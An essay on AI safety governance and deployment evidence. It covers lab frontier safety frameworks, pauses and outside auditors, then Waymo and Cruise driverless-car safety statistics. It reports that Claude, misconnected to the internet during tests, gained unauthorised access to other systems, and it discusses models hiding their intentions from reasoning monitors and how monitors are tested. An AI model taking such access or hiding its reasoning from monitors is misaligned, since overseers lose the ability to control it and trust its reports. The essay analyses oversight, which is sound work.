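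The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and for some levels also before using it widely inside the company. The levels are qualitative descriptions of what a model can do, so the company can use them to decide when to examine a model more closely, but not how much residual risk to accept. Google also obtained outside assessments of Gemini 3, including one from Apollo Research, before releasing it in November 2025.

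OpenAI's framework requires the company to write down why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. This is useful because a probability alone would include neither. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether the report needs updating. The factory could use the same practice, for instance by noting that its case no longer holds if the clothing changes.

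### Anthropic's case against pausing

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios. The company said those safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

The logic is sound. The factory can keep the robot arm running even though the camera system sometimes misses people, provided that the mat and the brakes work. But the argument needs evidence that the safeguards are both strong enough and actually in place. During tests, a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other systems because a planned safeguard was missing. OpenAI's slow response in September had a similar flaw. Regular drills, in which testers stage a violation and measure how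 long it takes to stop the run, would be more convincing than more documentation.

Anthropic once pledged to pause in some circumstances but withdrew the pledge in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports Anthropic's reason, which was that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue. This could be true even if the developer's own model is dangerous, so it gives no reason to think the model is safe.

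The argument is strongest for risks that any leading model would pose, such as helping criminals find security flaws. If Anthropic held back such a model, a less careful company might release one anyway. The argument is much weaker for harm during a company's own training. If an agent is about to break into someone's computers, stopping the run prevents that break-in no matter what other companies do.

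Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She thinks developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that how long they take will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both factors make developers more likely to end a pause too early, since market pressure is constant and nobody has a reliable way to verify alignment.

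### Who checks the developers

OpenAI sets its own criteria and can change them. It was rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, during the same weeks it was judging Astra. The company explained that real incidents had overtaken theoretical scenarios, and the changes it announced made the rules stricter. But a company can also relax its own rules, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge.

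The evidence on commercial pressure is mixed. Goryachev (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that tested its models for dangerous capabilities, in a restructuring before a public share sale. Staff in other groups took over the work. On the other hand, OpenAI delayed its research and accepted monitoring that it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. 罗 reports that Altman also ruled out a share sale in 2026 because so much safety work remained, but suspects that calls to slow down can also serve the companies already in the lead.

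Internal critics are more vulnerable. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say that they followed the company's rules as they understood them. They write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-regulation.

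The letter gives one side of the dispute, and outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the effect on colleagues matters because OpenAI's guidelines depend on someone being willing to write a dissenting report about a run that senior people want, and fewer employees will do this frankly if they fear for their jobs.

That worry does not apply to outside reviewers, but they depend on the developer for access and time. Apollo Research had little time with Astra, for example, and OpenAI released the model despite Apollo's doubts about what its tests could show. Under its framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice but does not have to, and it makes the decision itself.

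In September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff will examine its models and safeguards on site. The arrangements include cooling-off periods and procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

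These rules deal with the most obvious ways an assessor could become too friendly with OpenAI. Assessors still depend partly on the company, because it can decide whether there is a second phase. The value of the arrangement will become clearer the first time an assessor publishes a conclusion the company dislikes.

### A standard that developers share

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thinks the main obstacle to coordination is the lack of an agreed definition of a safe AI system, without which companies and governments have no basis for holding one another to account. In a talk summarised in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he proposed three criteria for an engineering approach to AI safety: assurance (there is good evidence that a system is safe), auditability (outsiders can check it) and efficiency (the cost is bearable). To meet these criteria, he suggested methods from civil and nuclear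 engineering, such as building systems from separate modules, using rules of thumb that tests have confirmed, and testing systems end to end.

By these criteria, OpenAI's arrangements, as written, do best on auditability because auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the safety case. Monitoring takes a lot of resources, but the company can evidently sustain it. Assurance is the weakest part because the company has not said what evidence would be enough.

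FAR.AI has also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests suggest that even a modest minimum would help, because the developers with the weakest protection lacked defences that their competitors already used.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University told the same workshop that independent verification organisations could assess AI systems for regulators and the public, supported by existing tools such as liability law, insurance and government purchasing. Insurance could be especially useful because an insurer that has to pay for an accident has its own reason to ask hard questions, while a reviewer hoping for another contract may not.

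Developers have started to ask for common rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanent outside oversight and compulsory checkpoints when American companies' models reach agreed capabilities. He was also willing to discuss limits on computing power. Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and for government measures, including stronger public institutions to test models before release.

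OpenAI made its most specific proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The plan would answer part of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, because rivals would have to stop at the same points.

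The first check would be whether people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not said where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Monitoring is a good subject for the check because developers rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal their real motives. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring is nevertheless becoming less effective, and that developers should not adopt changes that weaken it further.

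Developers could set a pass mark in the same form as the factory's. Suppose they agreed that monitors must miss fewer than one serious violation in 100, with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure rule, a monitor would have to catch all of about 300 independent test violations. Reviewers from outside the company would need to devise these violations and include some by models that try to conceal what they are doing, because a monitor that caught 300 clumsy attempts could still miss most of the careful ones.

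## Checking the decision after release: the case of driverless cars

Anyone who approves an AI system is predicting how often it will fail in use. The prediction can be wrong, so the people who run the system need a way to find out, and they should decide in advance what would make them withdraw it.

The factory's floor mat can reveal the camera system's misses even when nobody gets hurt. The camera system should trigger a stop before anyone steps on the mat, so if the mat triggers it first, the camera system has missed a person and the controller can record the miss. At 5,000 approaches a year, a camera system exactly at its limit of 1.8 misses in 100,000 will miss someone about once in 11 years. It has a 9% chance of at least one miss in the first year and about a 0.4% chance of two. The owners could therefore decide now to stop the arm and investigate after one miss, and to remove the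 camera system after two. A year without misses is weak evidence that the system is within its limit, because even a system ten times worse than the limit has a 41% chance of getting through a year without a miss.

Driverless cars have the longest public record of checking AI this way. Most of it comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities.

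### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

American car makers do not need federal approval to put a driverless system on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and press for a recall, and some states, including California, issue permits. Waymo therefore judges for itself whether its system is ready, much as frontier AI developers do.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as an assessment of the residual risk of each new deployment. Waymo checks a release against twelve acceptance criteria and uses the results in a wider safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the criteria cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will drive, known risks, and the monitoring needed to catch new ones. Waymo combines several methods because it thinks no single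 measurement can establish safety. It says it repeats the analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025).

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains one of the methods. Engineers assemble a set of dangerous situations for the area where the cars will operate and run the candidate software through each one in simulation. They count collisions and serious injuries, combine the results and compare them with criteria set beforehand. They also report how the new area differs from earlier ones and which situations are new. In these tests, Waymo compares the software with a much better driver than average, one who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger.

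Waymo then exposes the public to the software in stages. In July 2026, it was driving a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board, and was about to offer rides without a specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only to employees. In Houston, it invited people from a waiting list in February and opened the service to everyone in August.

These stages limit the harm from an unexpected fault, but they only reveal faults that are fairly common. Human drivers in Waymo's main cities are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that a new release has a lower rate. Monitoring has to continue after the full launch, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents it as a check on whether the cars meet the measures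 that the approval was based on.

### The record so far

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, a team led by Waymo researchers, published the standard comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and built a human benchmark from police records and traffic data for the same areas, leaving out motorways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

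Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 85% lower, but the interval was wider, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few such crashes.

Waymo now publishes a running version of the comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The table gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had over that distance. The first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo reports.

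| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
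| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

If we treat the benchmark as exact, three serious crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, the range is much narrower, about 79% to 85%. Even the low end of each range is a large improvement.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the road safety institute IIHS, reached a similar result with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports on 977 incidents involving driverless systems from several companies between 2021 and 2024. To get a set of crashes comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes, they judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had such crashes at a 68% lower rate than human drivers (rate ratio 0.32, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

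Their figures also help explain why rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and that reduction could be due to chance. Waymo's cars can keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but they have much less control over the driver behind.

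Some results were based on too little data to be useful. Waymo's measured rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from a third of the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer data are much more informative about cyclists, with nine injury crashes where 65 would be expected.

### Why the evidence on deaths is thin

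*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Driving is more dangerous per mile on city streets than on motorways, so this figure is probably too low. In the areas and on the types of road that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, about a tenth of the 58 crashes expected to cause serious injury or death.

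Waymo does not say how many of its three most serious crashes were fatal, but at least one probably was. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's comparison counts such crashes regardless of who was at fault.

With six fatal crashes expected, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 2% chance of at most one, a 6% chance of at most two and a 15% chance of at most three. So whether the evidence on deaths looks convincing depends on how we classify one or two crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applied only to a fleet with no deaths.

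Simulations provide some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but humans caused all the original crashes, so the simulations can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

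A large fall in serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same crashes cause both. But a fleet could in principle prevent most moderate crashes and still have a few exceptionally bad ones, and we need data from more miles of driving to find out whether it does.

### Is the comparison fair?

Critics object that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the drivers now on the road, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It can partly answer the objection about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models. Teoh and colleagues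 regard both comparisons as legitimate, but point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service safe.

Waymo's cars might also drive in easier conditions than the human drivers they are compared with. Waymo's cities have little snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for time of day. But the cars drive a lot in dense city centres, where crashes are more common.

The results depend heavily on how researchers adjust for location. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the weighting towards busy streets. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second, but the second comparison understates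 the reduction because the 0.67 includes minor injuries that are never reported to the police. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own method to both Waymo and human drivers, they found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city. We can therefore be quite confident that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, though the size of the reduction is too uncertain to quote to the nearest per cent.

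Another complication is that about half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo produced most of this evidence itself, but that matters less than it might seem because the company takes its crash data from public reports, publishes its data for others to check, and has put its methods through peer review. Still, even the IIHS researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage and on company reports, often partly redacted, for descriptions of the crashes.

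### Failures that crash rates hide

The most serious gap is that a crash rate counts only crashes. When an American school bus stops and extends its stop sign, drivers must wait because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 violations in a few months, including several after Waymo changed its software to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.

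None of this would have appeared in the table of crashes. Passing a school bus rarely ends in a collision, but when it does, the victim is likely to be a child. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance can also cause a death without hitting anyone. Monitoring therefore has to cover dangerous behaviour as well as injuries. In Austin, much of the evidence came from cameras on the school buses, which Waymo did not control. The failed first fix also shows why an operator should test a repair against the original failure before considering the problem solved.

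### Withdrawing permission

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California after one crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

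The crash data had already shown warning signs. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco than for Waymo's, although Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles and Waymo about a million. The regulator did not need to settle that comparison, because a car that moves off with a person underneath it has a fault that could recur, and a company that does not fully report such a fault undermines the monitoring that its permission depends on.

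Both reasons would also be good conditions for withdrawing other AI systems, because they don't require anyone to wait for a statistically significant number of injuries. They work best if the regulator and the operator agree on them before the first incident.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposing arguments about driverless cars, both based on when medical trials are stopped. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A computer scientist who co-wrote a book on the subject argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with this many deaths. The computer scientist's argument overlooks that patients die in many cancer trials, and what matters is whether more of them die with the treatment than without it. The comparison with medicine also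 counts against the neurosurgeon's argument, because doctors test one fixed drug and usually write down their stopping rules before they begin. Waymo's results would not justify expanding another company's service, or expanding a later version of Waymo's own without further checks.

Tesla's robotaxis are harder to check because the company publishes less data. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Teoh and colleagues reported in July 2026 that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable crash rate without knowing how many miles its robotaxis drove in each city, with and without an employee on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash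 types, which can be done for every company that reports crashes but does not show how often crashes happen.

Estimated mileage is a poor substitute for actual mileage data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated total driverless mileage from Waymo's announcements and its share of the industry, and found that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many very minor incidents, so some of the fall may be due to the new rule rather than better driving.

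### When an update makes the evidence out of date

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine all its software versions because, the company says, dividing them would leave too few miles for firm conclusions about each version. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version drove the last ten million of those miles and had injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have had about 38 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall reduction compared with human drivers would only have fallen from 82% to 79%.

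*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, involving three software versions, and estimated that the cars drove 116 million miles. If each version drove an equal share, that is about 39 million miles per version. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about eight crashes with serious injury or death, which is enough to judge each version on serious injuries, but less than one fatal crash. At this pace, Waymo replaces each version before anyone can learn much about its rate of fatal crashes.

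The simplest answer is regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests on the new version to see whether it fails where the old one succeeded. If the factory's supplier updates the network, the owners can replay the recordings of all 243,000 test approaches at ten a second and finish in under seven hours. The brakes and the mat have not changed, so most of the old evidence about them still holds. But the recordings lose their value as a test if the supplier has trained the network on them.

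Replaying recorded drives is less useful for a car, because a software version that brakes earlier than the recorded one would change what the driver behind does next. Engineers need a simulator that predicts the other driver's reaction, and evidence that its predictions are accurate.

A staged roll-out provides evidence from real roads while most of the fleet keeps the old version. Detecting a moderate change still takes a lot of driving. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the updated cars would have about 20 over 15 million miles instead of 10, which is roughly enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The operator can react sooner by also tracking more frequent events, such as minor contacts and traffic violations.

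Engineers can also use the old version's record as evidence that the new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues showed that this saves much testing only if the engineers are almost certain that the new version is no worse. That certainty could come from a simple safety subsystem that stays the same from version to version. If it catches nearly all the dangerous mistakes made by the part that learns, an update may barely change the car's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching the new ones. They treat a move to a new country like a new version, since either can change the failure rate.

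The US Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to medical devices in advance, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a plan with its device that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan needs the usual review.

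This means that much of the decision is about the procedure for making updates rather than the finished version, so the test and its pass mark must be strict enough to catch a bad update without the regulator's help. The factory's owners could agree on a similar plan with their supplier. It might let the supplier retrain the network whenever the work clothes change, if the new version passes tests on the old recordings and on a fixed number of new approaches by people wearing the new clothes. A network that also had to recognise people crawling would fall outside the plan and need a new safety case.
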